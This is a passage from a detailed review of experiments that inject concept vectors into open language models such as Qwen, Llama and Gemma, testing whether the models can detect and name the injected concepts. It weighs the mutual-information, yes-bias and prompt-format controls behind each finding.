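This would be 0 if the choice had nothing to do with the injection and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the choice revealed the concept every time. The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, slightly more than the 1.58 bits from always narrowing nine candidates to three. An earlier version of the study, with 16 prompts, reached at most 1.36 bits. For the accurate description, the document on AI introspection raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The larger models reached at most 1.19 bits (Qwen 72B) and 0.92 bits (Llama 70B).

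The averages conceal large differences between concepts. These are some of the results at layer 62 with the accurate description and the AI introspection document:

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average over all injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

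The model chose "programming" or "truth" three quarters of the time, whatever the researchers injected. It averaged about 30% accuracy over the nine concepts, against 11% for guessing. Mutual information doesn't require correct choices, because if a model always mistook fear for death and death for fear, its answers would still show which of the two it had received. In Vogel's test the model became more likely than not to report a "cat" injection, but it almost never picked cats from the list.

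vgel and colleagues chose the nine concepts partly because the model detected them well in earlier trials. The 39.9% may therefore be higher than it would be for a random set of words. The selection matters less for the choice test, which they ran afterwards.

Across the 24 prompts, those that made Qwen 32B say "yes" more often after an injection also tended to yield more information about the concept, with a correlation of 0.68. This is the best evidence that the helpful prompts bring out a real ability, since a lower threshold for "yes" shouldn't help a model choose from a list. But neither larger model showed a significant correlation. The prompt with the highest mutual information asks poetically whether a concept is "echoing" and adds the history of human introspection. With that prompt, Qwen 32B did no better than chance at telling whether there had been an injection.

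### A concept can linger without being recognised

Lederman and Mahowald object that the choice test doesn't distinguish between two reasons for picking a concept. The model might recognise that someone injected "programming", or the injection might have left the concept active, making "programming" the item it was most likely to pick. If the earlier text had discussed programming, a model asked to guess would probably pick the same item, and that wouldn't count as introspection.

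Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that their test excludes a simpler version of this. The model has to produce a digit whose meaning changes with each shuffle, and they remove the vector before it does, so a bias towards saying the word "programming" wouldn't produce the right answer. They concede that the altered cache may keep the concept active, and that a later layer may match it to the list without representing it as something that happened to the model.

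They say the model reports interventions in a way that depends on the concept, but they don't claim that it monitors its own states as such. They acknowledge that a sense of something unusual combined with a lingering concept could produce both of their main results. The prompt that reveals the most about the concept reveals nothing about whether there was an injection, as one would expect if the concept can linger without the sense of something unusual.

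### Ferrara: a constant answer with varying confidence

Emilio Ferrara of the University of Southern California found a similar gap between what a model says and what can be measured, though on a different task. He tested eight open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. While a model worked on a standard benchmark question, he altered part of its computation, for example by zeroing, scaling or replacing activations. He then asked the model whether anything had changed and how confident it was in its answer. Control runs used the same questions with no alteration.

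Ferrara scores the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen control run, with ties counting as half. Over 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the AUROC was 0.5007, where chance is 0.5. The answers were uninformative because Qwen2.5-7B practically always answered that nothing had changed and Mistral 7B nearly always answered that something had.

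The activations contained the information, since a linear probe could distinguish altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. After Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen to report one kind of alteration, the model correctly classified all 100 altered and 100 control runs.

The untrained Qwen model's confidence also carried some of this information. In a smaller set of runs, the model answered "no change" in all 94 altered and all 96 control runs that Ferrara could score, but its average stated confidence was 0.620 in the altered runs and 0.858 in the controls. Confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara initially took this as a sign that the model knew whether its report was correct. He corrects that interpretation on the page for his software, *OWMI* (Ferrara, 2026), explaining that because the model always gave the same answer, it was correct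 only when nothing had been altered.

One close parallel with Qwen 32B is that both models keep answering "no" while a graded measure shifts in the direction one would expect from detection. Ferrara's near-chance result for the answers doesn't contradict Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, because he scored the models' written answers, which hide small shifts in probability.

The studies aren't comparable in other ways either. Ferrara didn't inject concepts, so his models had no injected concept to detect or name, and he didn't give them a document explaining how they might detect a change. The confidence result also comes from the strongest of eight models, chosen after the fact. Sridharan's explanation would predict that result, a model becoming less sure of "no" after a disturbance, unless the model's confidence in answers to unrelated questions stays the same.

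## Qwen 235B and Llama 405B: noticing an injection without knowing what it was

When "cat" was injected, Qwen 32B could report an injection but couldn't pick cats from a list. Lederman and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, studied this gap in two much larger models. They argue that a model can detect that something unusual has happened to it without detecting what. When the model does name the right concept, they think it does so because of steering, meaning that the vector makes it more likely to talk about that concept. They call this the content-agnostic hypothesis.

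### 821 concepts in two large models

They used Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, the largest open models in their families, and built on Neev Parikh's published code for repeating the Claude experiment. They kept Lindsey's prompt and added 771 common English nouns, from "ability" to "youth", to his 50 words. They ran one trial for each combination of concept, layer and strength, which gave 61,575 injection trials for Qwen and, after they excluded some strengths, 26,272 for Llama. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model, graded the replies.

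| | Qwen 235B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers tested | 15, from 20 to 90 | 8, from 20 to 90 |
| Strengths in the results | 3.5 to 6 | 7 to 10 |
| Detection, worst to best layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Correct identification, worst to best layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These rates are averages over all the strengths at a layer, so luck at a single setting can't have inflated them much. With so few control trials, the true false positive rate could be as high as 11.6% for Qwen and 7.1% for Llama. The rates at the best layers are far above these limits, but those at the worst layers are below them.

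In Qwen, detection peaked at layer 30 and correct identification at layer 70. If the model detected an injection by recognising the concept, one would expect both to peak at about the same layer. In Llama, both peaked at layer 30.

Part of this effect may be a yes-bias specific to this kind of prompt rather than detection, because at many layers Qwen said "yes" as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. The models may also have detected some injections that they denied. When they denied an injection, the ratio of p(yes) to p(no) in their middle layers was still often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials.

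### Which replies count

Lederman and Mahowald leave out replies that the grader judged garbled, off topic or hallucinated. This is reasonable, because such replies are weak evidence of what the model noticed, but it can make detection look more common than it is. Suppose 90% of the 821 replies at some injection setting are excluded, and the model claims to detect a thought in 40 of the remaining 82. The detection rate is then 49%, although those 40 replies make up only 5% of all trials. Lindsey counted incoherent replies as failures, so his 20% for Opus 4.1 is not directly comparable with these figures.

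The choice of strengths also favours Llama. Lederman and Mahowald tested nine strengths, from 3 to 11, but kept only those with detection of at least 25% at the best layer and at least 5% usable replies at every layer. Strengths 3 to 6 failed the first condition. At strength 11, almost all of Llama's replies were incoherent. Selecting strengths by their detection rate is acceptable in a study of how detection works, but the 31.7% figure therefore covers only strengths at which Llama was already known to detect injections.

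Merrill found no effect in the same Llama model that Lederman and Mahowald tested. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* treats that null result as evidence against introspection being a general property of large post-trained models. But whether Llama detects injections depends heavily on their strength, so a null result counts against the ability only if the tests included the strengths at which Lederman and Mahowald found the effect. Lederman and Mahowald also count a "yes" with the wrong concept as a detection, which would be a failure under Lindsey's criterion.

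### Mostly apples

Their first argument comes from the models' mistakes. If a model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should tend to be related to that concept. It might guess "river" for "ocean", for example. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Dog" came second at 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

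The other wrong guesses also tended to be ordinary words. Lederman and Mahowald compared them with the injected concepts using published ratings of how concrete and how pleasant words are. Excluding "apple", 918 of Qwen's wrong guesses had an average concreteness of 4.06, compared with 3.70 for the injected concepts, and were also more pleasant. Llama's guesses were likewise more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

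For Qwen, "apple" does seem to be a default. Without an injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.1% when asked for the first word that comes to mind. Llama is harder to explain, because it gives "apple" only 0.01% in reply to "Name a word" and is more likely to say "cloud". Lederman and Mahowald do not settle why, but suggest that steering itself may make "apple" more likely. That would still fit their hypothesis, as long as it happens regardless of which concept is injected.

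Supplying the "yes" without an injection would show each model's default guess more directly. Anthropic's researchers did this with Sonnet 4.5 and got "elephant".

### How the scoring hides related guesses

The grading instructions weaken the argument from wrong guesses. They tell Haiku to be "VERY lenient", accepting guesses with related meanings, such as "weather" for "lightning" or "hamburger" for "food", and marking only clearly unrelated ones as wrong. This is partly why the wrong guesses are unrelated to the injected concepts.

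At layer 30, Llama reported an injection in 31.7% of usable replies and named the right concept, or something close to it, in 12.9%. It therefore gave an acceptable name in about 41% of its reported detections, far more than it would by guessing among hundreds of nouns. If the content-agnostic hypothesis is correct, steering must explain all of these acceptable names.

The ratings of concreteness and pleasantness could provide a better test, but a difference in averages isn't enough to show that the guesses are unrelated to the injected concepts. The guesses can be more pleasant overall and still depend on the concepts, for example if injecting "grief" leads to gloomier guesses than injecting "picnic". Checking this would require comparing each guess with the concept that was injected.

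A strong default answer could also hide a weak signal about the injected word. Lederman and Mahowald generated replies with a common setting that limits each choice to the most likely tokens, keeping only as many as are needed to reach 80% of the total probability. Suppose that, when the model names the thought, "apple" has a probability of 82% and the injected word has 18%. The model will then say "apple" every time, even though the injection has made the injected word far more likely.

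Measuring the probabilities of all the candidate words would reveal such a signal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found one in Qwen 32B using their nine-item list, but such a signal doesn't show whether the model recognised the concept.

### Planting the word in the conversation

In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald tried to change identification without changing detection. They replaced the model's "Ok." in Lindsey's prompt with the concept they were about to inject, so that the model appears to say "Bread." for no reason.

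The odd word alone did not lead either model to report an injection, and the false positive rate remained 0%. With an injection, it helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect it:

| Model | Largest gain in detection | Largest gain in identification |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 235B | 22.7% to 34.1% (layer 75) | 6.1% to 23.8% (layer 35) |
| Llama 405B | 28.7% to 36.5% (layer 40) | 8.1% to 17.4% (layer 40) |

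Identification improved more than detection at every layer. Small percentages have more room to grow, but the result also holds for odds. In the table, the odds of detection grew by a factor of 1.8 in Qwen and 1.4 in Llama, while the odds of correct identification grew by factors of 4.8 and 2.4.

Qwen's baseline detection rates differ between this experiment and the main results, though the prompt is the same. Without the planted word, Qwen's detection rate here ranges from 19.0% to 36.6% over layers 20 to 80. In the main results, it ranges from 3.6% at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30. The paper does not explain the difference, so Qwen's absolute rates are uncertain, but the comparison between planted and unplanted words may still be sound.

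The experiment is good evidence that detection and identification can change by different amounts. It is weaker evidence that detection doesn't depend on content, because a model with only a vague sense of the concept would also find it easier to name when shown the word.

The planted word increased detection only when there was an injection, which also needs an explanation. The word may have added to a general sense that something was odd, or the models may have said "yes" more readily when they had a word to offer. They may also have registered that the word matched the altered activations, in which case detection would depend on content. Planting one concept and injecting another would help distinguish these explanations, since only the last requires the two to match.

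### Stopping the injection before the reply

The third experiment tested only Qwen. The vector was injected while the model read the question, as before, but the injection stopped at the end of the user's message. The model detected injections about as often but mentioned the concept much less often, especially after injections at middle and late layers. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model decides early whether there was an injection, and that naming the concept depends on continued steering.

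This result is the most direct support for their view that steering produces the name. A model that had recognised the concept while reading the question should still have been able to name it afterwards. The result also answers one objection to the original experiment, because it shows that the "yes" doesn't depend on a vector acting during the reply.

However, the model can choose between "yes" and "no" almost as soon as the injection ends, while it usually names the concept about a dozen words later. It might have registered both the injection and the concept at first, then lost the concept, the weaker of the two, before naming it. Asking for the concept first and the yes-or-no answer second would show how much of the difference is due to timing.

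Other models do better after the injection has stopped, as Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's test with the "yes" supplied. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes a similar test on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, two models that carry information forward in a recurrent memory. When a strong injection was applied during the question and the "yes" was supplied, the injected word was the most likely next token for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. According to the paper, this doesn't show that either model would have detected the injection unprompted.

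These tests used different kinds of injection, so they don't contradict the Qwen result. They show that information about a concept can outlast the injection and be specific enough for the model to name the concept. They don't show whether the model uses that information to detect the injection.

### Correct names come late

In their last experiment, Lederman and Mahowald found that correct names appear later in the reply than wrong ones. If the name came from the same recognition that produced the "yes", correct names should appear at least as early. An earlier version of the paper gives the positions for Qwen at four layers and two strengths. "Apple" and the other wrong guesses came about 11 to 13 words into the reply. Correct names came after about 15 words on average when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 words when it was at layer 35.

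They propose that the model starts with its default guess and says something else only if the vector has had enough time to change that guess. The vector was active throughout these replies, so each additional word was another opportunity for it to change the guess.

The model also named concepts inconsistently. The researchers repeated the trials several times for each of 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength, and the model named the right concept every time in only 9. They argue that if the model had access to the concept, it should identify it as consistently as it detects the injection.

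Neither result rules out a weak signal, which could affect the reply slowly and only some of the time. A model that writes 43 words before naming the concept may also have picked up hints from its own text, as in Lindsey's "amphitheaters" trial. This third route to the name would involve neither direct steering nor recognition. Measuring the timing after the injection has stopped would test the steering explanation, because a vector that is still acting could no longer account for the delay.

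### Is naming more than steering?

The four experiments give stronger evidence that detection is separate from identification than that steering explains every correct name. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also supports the separation, since it found that the two tasks rely on different circuits in different layers of Gemma 3 27B. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of injected pain states, the Llama model detected injections in only one condition, and there it could not reliably identify what had been injected.

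Testing the second claim requires knowing how often the same injection makes a model say the concept when nobody mentions injected thoughts. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that accept both images and text. They showed each model a plain gray image and injected a concept as it wrote its answer. In one version they asked the model to say whether it detected an injected thought and name it, and in the other they asked for the first word that came to mind.

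| Model | Detected the injection | Named the exact concept as a thought | Gave the concept as first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |

Qwen3-VL fits the content-agnostic hypothesis well. It detected most injections but named the concept less often than when it was asked for a word. Gemma does not fit it easily, because asking about injected thoughts made it about nine times as likely to name the concept under the same injection. Among the models that followed the first-word task's instructions, only Gemma named concepts more often when asked about thoughts.

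Gemma's result could depend on the wording. Qwen 235B's probability of saying "apple" ranges from 2% to 97% across requests that seem almost equivalent, so Gemma may have a stronger default answer for "first word that comes to mind" than for a thought. Steering would then succeed more often on the question about a thought, even if Gemma recognized nothing. Ruling this out would require several differently worded baselines, but a ninefold difference is enough to make the content-agnostic hypothesis doubtful as a description of every model.

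Detection rates also depend on the concept. The words that Qwen 235B detected most often included "effect", "statement" and "program", and Llama's included "personality" and "forest". This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a model could detect some concepts more readily than others without identifying them. Lederman and Mahowald don't rescale their vectors to equal length, so some concepts may simply cause a larger disturbance. Lindsey's reversed vectors, which Opus 4.1 detected without naming anything related, also suggest that a model can notice an injection without knowing what it was.

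### The comparison with human self-report

Lederman and Mahowald compare their models with the account of human introspection in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They interpret the paper as saying that people really can notice that something unusual has happened in their minds, but then make up what it was. For example, someone who feels uneasy and blames the coffee may correctly notice a change but misidentify its cause. Qwen's "Yes" and then "apple" would likewise be an accurate report followed by an invention.

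A model that misidentifies the injected content may still be right that something happened, just as people who give the wrong reason for a feeling may still have the feeling.

But Nisbett and Wilson wrote mainly about the causes of people's judgements and behaviour. They argued that people have little direct access to the processes that produce their judgements, and explain those judgements with whatever theory seems plausible. They accepted that people know a good deal about the contents of their minds, such as what they are paying attention to. A person thinking about bread normally knows that the thought is about bread, even if they can't say what brought it to mind. On the content-agnostic hypothesis, the models have no such access to content. Their made-up answers also look different from people's, since "apple" is a default word and not a plausible theory about what happened.

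The comparison also assumes that the first half of the model's report, the "yes", is introspective. Singh and colleagues question this even when the detection is accurate, because a model that was only reacting to an irregularity could also say "yes" and then mention apples.

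## Qwen 235B and Llama 405B: questions whose answer should be no

Lederman and Mahowald's explanation of Qwen's "apple" guesses assumes that the "yes" before the wrong guess reports a real detection. To check this, they made the same injections while asking questions whose answer should be "no". The injections rarely changed the answers to plain questions, but changed many more answers when the question kept the wording of the injection prompt. After further tests with longer and shorter prompts, they lost confidence in a main conclusion of the first version of their paper.

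### Twenty plain questions

The test used the ten concepts each model had detected most often, injected at 15 layers and five strengths. Each model got 20 yes-or-no questions about the world or itself, which makes 750 injection trials per question and 15,000 per model. Choosing the best-detected concepts makes the test stricter because, if a yes-bias had caused those detections, these concepts should show it most clearly.

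| Question | Qwen: answer before, "yes" with injection | Llama: answer before, "yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model remember earlier chats with the user? | Yes, 54.0% | No, 0.1% |
| Could a normal fire at home destroy a diamond? | Yes, 51.5% | Yes, 30.1% |
| Does a snake have eyelids? | No, 2.9% | No, 11.2% |
| Is the model especially interested in fruit? | No, 22.7% | No, 0.7% |
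| The other 16 questions, on average | No, 0.4% | No, 0.1% |

These injections therefore don't make either model say "yes" to everything, which agrees with Lindsey's result for Opus 4.1. However, the averages include settings at which replies break down. A fifth of Llama's trials used strength 11, where almost all its replies to the detection question were incoherent. If incoherent replies count as trials without a "yes", the true rates are somewhat higher, but any reasonable correction would still leave a rate of 0.1% small.

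The fruit question is an odd exception. None of the ten concepts injected into Qwen was a fruit (they included "editor" and "statement"), yet Qwen often claimed a special interest in fruits. Lederman and Mahowald connect this with its habit of guessing "apple". An injection may make Qwen more likely to talk about apples, whatever the concept is. They had suggested such an effect to explain why Llama guessed "apple", but Llama hardly ever claimed an interest in fruit.

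On the two questions Qwen initially answered "yes", its rate of "yes" answers fell to about half with an injection, as expected if it had lost confidence. Llama's rate on the question about diamonds fell to 30.1%, which lost confidence alone can't easily explain. However, Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, so it is unclear how firm the initial answers were.

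Lederman and Mahowald also used the logit lens on the questions that the models had answered "no". At most layers, the ratio of p(yes) to p(no) stayed at or below its level without an injection, so the injection slightly favoured "no". On the detection question, the ratio rose even in trials where the model then denied an injection. They give the size of that rise as 10 to 1,000 times in one place and at least a million times in another, but either would be a clear contrast with the other questions. The logit lens readings come from intermediate layers, so they don't contradict *Introspection or entropy*, where injections moved the final logits of firm "no" answers towards "yes".

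### The same story with a different question

The plain questions leave out the story about a researcher who injects thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald also wrote three kinds of control that keep some or all of it.

In the third-person control, Qwen or Llama reads a transcript in which a researcher gives the usual prompt to a fictional AI model. It then has to say whether it believes that somebody injected a thought into the fictional model. The experimenters inject the vector into Qwen or Llama itself. At many layers, the models said "yes" about the fictional model roughly as often as about themselves, and at some injection strengths more often. Lederman and Mahowald take this as a sign of a general bias towards "yes" for claims in this format, which makes it doubtful that the reports at those layers are introspective.

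For the second kind, they told Qwen that half the trials would involve some experience and the other half would be controls. The experiences were seeing mental images, having hands, feeling touch and seeing the user's face. They injected all 821 concepts at layers 20 to 30 and strengths 5 to 6. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen claimed to have hands in 29% of replies.

The last control keeps the original story word for word but ends with the question "Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind?" Qwen always answered "no" without an injection, but with one it answered "yes" in 16.3% of replies at layer 30 and strength 6, and less often at later layers.

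The cow question is at least as absurd as asking whether penguins live at the North Pole, to which Qwen said "yes" in only 0.1% of injection trials. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the penguin figure averages over all layers and injection strengths, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the story strongly affects the answers. Without the story, a model strongly favors "no" on the penguin question. Reading that someone can inject thoughts into minds gives it less reason to be confident in any answer, so a weaker injection can change what it says.

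### How much of the detection rate is left

Lederman and Mahowald accept that injection makes Qwen somewhat more willing to affirm unusual claims about itself. They still think the model has some real access to its internal states, because it reported injected thoughts in 30–60% of replies at comparable settings, more often than it claimed hands or accepted the story about the cow. They add that the effect depends on how plausible the claim is, and that an experimenter can inject a thought, whereas a language model can't have hands.

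Plausibility could also produce this pattern without any access, because a more plausible claim may start closer to "yes", so that the same push has a larger effect. The table shows the result if an injection added six logits to logit(yes) − logit(no) on every question. The starting values are invented to match the observed rates, with the detection rate set at the top of its range.

| Question | Chance of "yes" before | Chance of "yes" after |
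|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 0.4% | 60% |
| Do you have hands? | 0.1% | 29% |
| Is Trump injecting thoughts into a cow? | 0.05% | 16% |
| Do penguins live at the North Pole? | 0.0002% | 0.1% |

A single push of this size would reproduce all four results. Qwen's 30 control trials are too few to tell whether its chance of answering yes to the detection question without an injection is 0.4% or 0.05%, because the most likely result at either rate is no false positives. Measuring the final logits for all these questions without an injection would show whether their starting points differ enough for a single push to explain the results. The logit-lens readings are some evidence against a uniform push, because the ratio did not rise on the plain questions, but those questions were asked without the story.

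The hands question has a different weakness as a test of yes-bias. The prompt states that half the trials involve having hands, so if Qwen detects only that something is unusual, it could mistake that for having hands. A "yes" would then be a real detection with the wrong interpretation, much like an answer of "apple". The third-person control allows a similar mistake, since a model could detect a disturbance in its own state and attribute it to the model in the transcript.

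This explanation is weaker for the question about the cow, because a disturbance in Qwen's own state is no reason to believe anything about a cow. The 16.3% is therefore the cleanest estimate here of how far the story and the injection together push Qwen towards "yes". If the questions start equally far from "yes", that push leaves most of the detection rate at layer 30 unexplained, but if they don't, it leaves much less unexplained.

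### The case for direct access

In the first version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald drew a stronger conclusion from the third-person control, which they interpreted as evidence of direct access, meaning that the models draw on their internal states and don't merely infer an injection from the text. At early layers, the models reported injections in themselves far more often than in the other model. This first-person advantage was largest at layers 25 to 35 in Qwen and 40 to 50 in Llama, and it appeared at all the strengths in the main results.

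They wanted to rule out the explanation that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls "probability matching". On this explanation, injecting "bread" makes the model assign a higher probability to text about bread. When the model in the conversation only says "Ok.", the injected model assigns that reply a lower probability than it normally would and infers that something is wrong. It would be making this inference from the text, though with probabilities distorted by the injection. It could make the same inference about anyone's transcript, so a large first-person advantage counts against probability matching.

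They also planted the concept word in the third-person transcript, so that the other model appeared to say "Bread." instead of "Ok." Without an injection, Qwen answered in 58% of trials that somebody had injected a thought into the other model, and Llama did so in 29%. The planted word alone never led either to report an injection in itself. With an injection, Qwen's rate for the other model fell, to as low as 34% at layer 45, presumably because steering a model towards bread makes "Bread." less surprising to it. Llama's rate rose slightly.

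Qwen's fall from 58% to 34% is good evidence that injection doesn't push the model towards "yes" on every question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw a similar fall in Qwen 32B with the poetic text about attention and the accurate description of the intervention. The probability of "yes" was 47% without an injection and lower with one.

Ferrara points out that the observer in the third-person control is the same injected model, asked to take a third-person view. The control therefore shows how an injection changes the model's answers about somebody else. It can't measure what an outsider could infer from the text, so the contrast between self and other doesn't provide the third-party comparison that Song and colleagues require. Ferrara proposes using a copy of the model that reads only the visible text and receives no injection. Before the reply begins, this copy could do no better than chance,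 because the text is the same with and without an injection. Afterwards, it could use clues such as an unexpected mention of the ocean.

### Longer and shorter prompts

The two conditions also differed in length. In the first-person condition, the model took part in a short conversation with the researcher. In the third-person condition, it read a long message containing an introduction to a transcript, the quoted transcript and a question about it.

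To test whether this difference mattered, Lederman and Mahowald wrote three long prompts about Qwen itself. Each described the same transcript as a conversation between a researcher and "yourself". One asked whether the researcher had injected a thought, another asked whether Qwen believed so, and the last asked whether it detected a thought now, "based on your current internals". At early layers, all three produced about as few reports as the third-person prompt. The first-person advantage, which had looked like introspection, mostly disappeared when the first-person questions used the same long format.

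They then tried the reverse, a short prompt about another model. The researcher addresses both Qwen and a second participant called Chat, says the thoughts will go into Chat, and asks Qwen whether it detects one there. Reports about Chat were far more common than reports about the other model in the long transcript, but still often significantly rarer than Qwen's reports about itself.

| Qwen, early layers | Short conversation | Long transcript |
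|---|---|---|
| Question about itself | Many reports | Few reports |
| Question about another model | Fewer than about itself, but far more than with the long transcript | Few reports |

The original comparison was between the top left and bottom right of this table, so both the subject and the format changed. When only the subject changes, the gap is small with the long transcript and moderate with the short conversation. Lederman and Mahowald say that the remaining gap supports direct access, but they are less confident than before because the results depend so much on the prompt and because Chat has an unfamiliar role in the short conversation. Qwen may answer questions about such a participant differently for reasons unrelated to access.

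The same problem weakens the argument from the planted word. The 58% for another model came from a long transcript and the 0% for Qwen itself came from a short conversation, so the format may explain some of the difference. A test using a long first-person transcript with "Bread." in it would show how much of the difference is due to format.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that prompt length caused the original gap. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the long prompts also put the conversation inside a quotation, and Qwen may treat a quoted conversation as something that happened elsewhere even when the prompt says "yourself". To isolate length, they could keep the live conversation and add irrelevant text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used Latin filler as a control of this kind, and it made Qwen 32B more accurate with the vague prompt. Extra text can therefore help or hurt,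 so a control prompt of a different length could make detection look better or worse than it is.

### Picking the layers where the control looks best

Even after the change of mind, one could argue that introspection occurs only at the early layers, where reports about the self are clearly more common than in the original third-person control. A large gap at one layer is unlikely to be due to chance, because each rate is based on roughly 700 to 800 usable replies and has a margin of error of about 3 to 5 percentage points.

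But a large gap can come from a high rate in the first-person condition or a low rate in the control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Qwen reported injections in itself in 40% of replies at every layer, while the long transcript lowered its reports about the other model to 5% at layers 25 to 35 and to 35% at all other layers. The gap would be largest at layers 25 to 35 only because the long prompt suppresses "yes" most there, since the rate of self-reports would be the same at every layer.

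The long first-person prompts reveal this mistake because they change the format but keep the subject. Testing the chosen layers on new concepts would miss it, since the new trials would use the same two prompts.

The choice of layers also affected other experiments. Lederman and Mahowald used only layers 20 to 35 to measure how soon Qwen names the concept, partly because the first-person advantage was strong there. They asked the question about hands only up to layer 30, so it is unknown whether Qwen would answer yes more often at later layers, where its reports about another model become more common. Layer 70, where Qwen was best at naming the injected concept, lies well outside the range with the largest first-person advantage.

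## Injections compared with odd prompts: the test for general anomaly detection

Questions about cows and snakes show how much an injection biases a model towards answering "yes", but they don't show what the model responds to when it notices something. The anomaly detector that Lindsey suggests as a mechanism would detect injections, but it might also respond to a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which the prompt is strange but nothing is injected.

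### Evidence from random vectors

Lindsey's evidence for an anomaly detector is mixed. Opus 4.1 noticed 9 in 100 random vectors, which don't stand for any concept, so detection can't depend entirely on recognising one. But the random vectors had to be two to four times as long as the concept vectors that worked best, and the model noticed some concepts more readily than others. A detector that responded only to the size of a disturbance would not behave like this.

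A collection of narrower detectors, each responding to a single meaningful direction in the activations, might respond more strongly to a concept vector than to a longer random vector. A random vector of length L typically has a component of about L/√n along any given direction, where n is the number of values per token. In Llama 8B, n = 4,096, so a random vector of length 8 contributes about 8/64 = 0.125 to a given detector. A concept vector of length 2 that points exactly along the detector's direction contributes 2, or 16 times as much.

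The random vectors also count against the crudest possible detector, the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues describe, which depends only on the length of an activation. If u is the added vector, the new squared length is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·u + ‖u‖²

A random u is nearly perpendicular to h, so the middle term is small and the result depends mostly on u's length. The rule should therefore detect long random vectors more easily than shorter concept vectors, unless the concept vectors point along h. Opus 4.1 instead detected the shorter concept vectors more easily. A length rule could still operate at a later layer if the layers in between amplify concept vectors more than random ones.

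### Trials in which only the text is odd

None of this shows whether the detector responds to interventions in particular. Lindsey's design can't show it either, because only the injection trials are unusual. Suppose a model reports an injection on 40 of 100 injection trials and on none of 100 control trials, so all 40 reports are correct. If it also reports an injection on 40 of 100 trials with a strange prompt, only half of its 80 reports are correct, and the original design would not have revealed the 40 false ones.

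Singh and colleagues call their third condition "gaslight". The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, using phrases such as "You can't stop thinking about" and "Everything you say must be related to", followed by the concept. They add no vector in this condition. They used 32 concepts, from apple and sushi to vagueness and patience.

The researchers asked about each trial using two versions of the question. The two-way version mentions only injections and control trials, and the model starts its answer with the number for one or the other. The three-way version adds a third numbered option, saying that on a third of the trials the experimenter will "manipulate the prompt to make you talk about a certain word". The researchers varied the order of the options. Because the model answers with a number, a push towards the word "yes" would not favour any option.

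For the injection trials, they rescaled the concept vector to length 1, except for Gemma, whose activations are very large. They then multiplied the vector by the strength and added it to the tokens of the final question, "Trial 1: What do you detect?" For most models, they stopped the injection before the reply, because continuing it made the text unintelligible. For Gemma, they continued it through the reply, because injecting into the prompt alone did not affect its answers to neutral prompts.

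### Results for each model

The newest version of the study covers five open models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 32B. In its introduction, Singh and colleagues write that four models frequently mistook obsession prompts for injections. The exception is presumably Qwen2.5 72B, which hardly ever reported any intervention. An earlier version gives more detailed results for four of the five models. In the table, "Lindsey's pattern" means very few false positives and a clear rate of detection.

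| Model | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Lindsey's pattern with both wordings of the prompt | Near chance, with too many answers of "injection" |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lindsey's pattern with both wordings | Did not reliably tell injections from obsession prompts |
| Gemma 3 27B | Lindsey's pattern with one wording | Strong preference for "control" |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Almost never reported an intervention | Reported one in at most 7.7% of the trials that had one |

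When given two options, Llama 70B also classified obsession prompts as injections. Singh and colleagues say that if detection were enough for introspection, this model would be much more introspective than the Claude models. The comparison favors Llama because they score only the number at the start of the answer, whereas an answer also had to identify the right concept to count towards Lindsey's 20%.

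The two-way mistake is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about olives might reasonably choose "injected thought" when the only other option is nothing at all. The three-way version rules out this explanation.

Qwen2.5 72B adds little to the argument because it reported nothing, so it couldn't have confused the two kinds of intervention. It reached 88.6% accuracy when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added their document on AI introspection, so its failure here may be due to the prompt or the injection settings.

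### How they chose the prompts and settings

For each model, Singh and colleagues tried 28 to 60 combinations of layer and strength and reported the one at which the model was most accurate. They first ran 500 injection trials per combination, or about 16 per concept, then repeated the best settings with 250 trials per concept. The results are averages across concepts, some of which were much easier to detect than others.

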